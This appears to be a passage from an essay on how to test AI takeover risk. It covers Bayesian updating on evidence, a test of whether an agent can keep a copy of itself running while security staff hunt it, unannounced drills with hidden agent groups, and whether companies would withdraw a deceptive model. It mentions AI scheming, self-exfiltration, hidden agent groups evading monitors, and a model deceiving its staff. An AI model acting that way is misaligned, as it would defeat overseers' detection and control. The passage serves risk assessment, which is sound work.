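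Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that leading systems have motives that could lead to takeover. They think a yes has a 60% chance if the systems have such motives and a 20% chance if they don't. A yes would then raise their estimate to 25%, and a no would lower it to about 5.3%. Weighted by the 24% chance of a yes and the 76% chance of a no, these two estimates average to the original 10%. Someone who worries about patient schemers would expect a no in either case, because a schemer would decline such a small prize. This would be a poor test for them, and evidence from inside the model would be more useful.

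A capability test should target the step that the doubter thinks is hardest. If that step is surviving a search, the test could give an agent a small budget on an isolated network and see whether it can keep a working copy of itself running for 30 days while a professional security team hunts for it. This would make the third part of the METR question precise by specifying how long the agent must last and against whom. It would not persuade someone like Steckler, who doubts that agents could overcome an army. He might learn more from a military exercise in which agents try to take control of equipment that soldiers are defending.

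Companies could test detection with unannounced drills. A few employees would start a hidden group of harmless agents without telling the monitoring staff, then record how long the staff took to notice the group, work out what it was and shut it down. Timing each step separately would show where a response fails. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff noticed the message boards several times before they understood them.

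One drill would show very little. If staff missed three groups out of 20, the measured failure rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. Drills also cover only the hiding places their organisers think of, so outsiders should design some of the drills.

Willingness to act is harder to test with a drill, because everyone knows the drill will end. It can help to ask whether a company would withdraw a model within a week of finding strong evidence that the model had deliberately deceived its staff, if that model brought in at least a tenth of the company's revenue. OpenAI's shutdown of a model in July 2026 does not settle this question, because the model was internal and no customer was paying for it.
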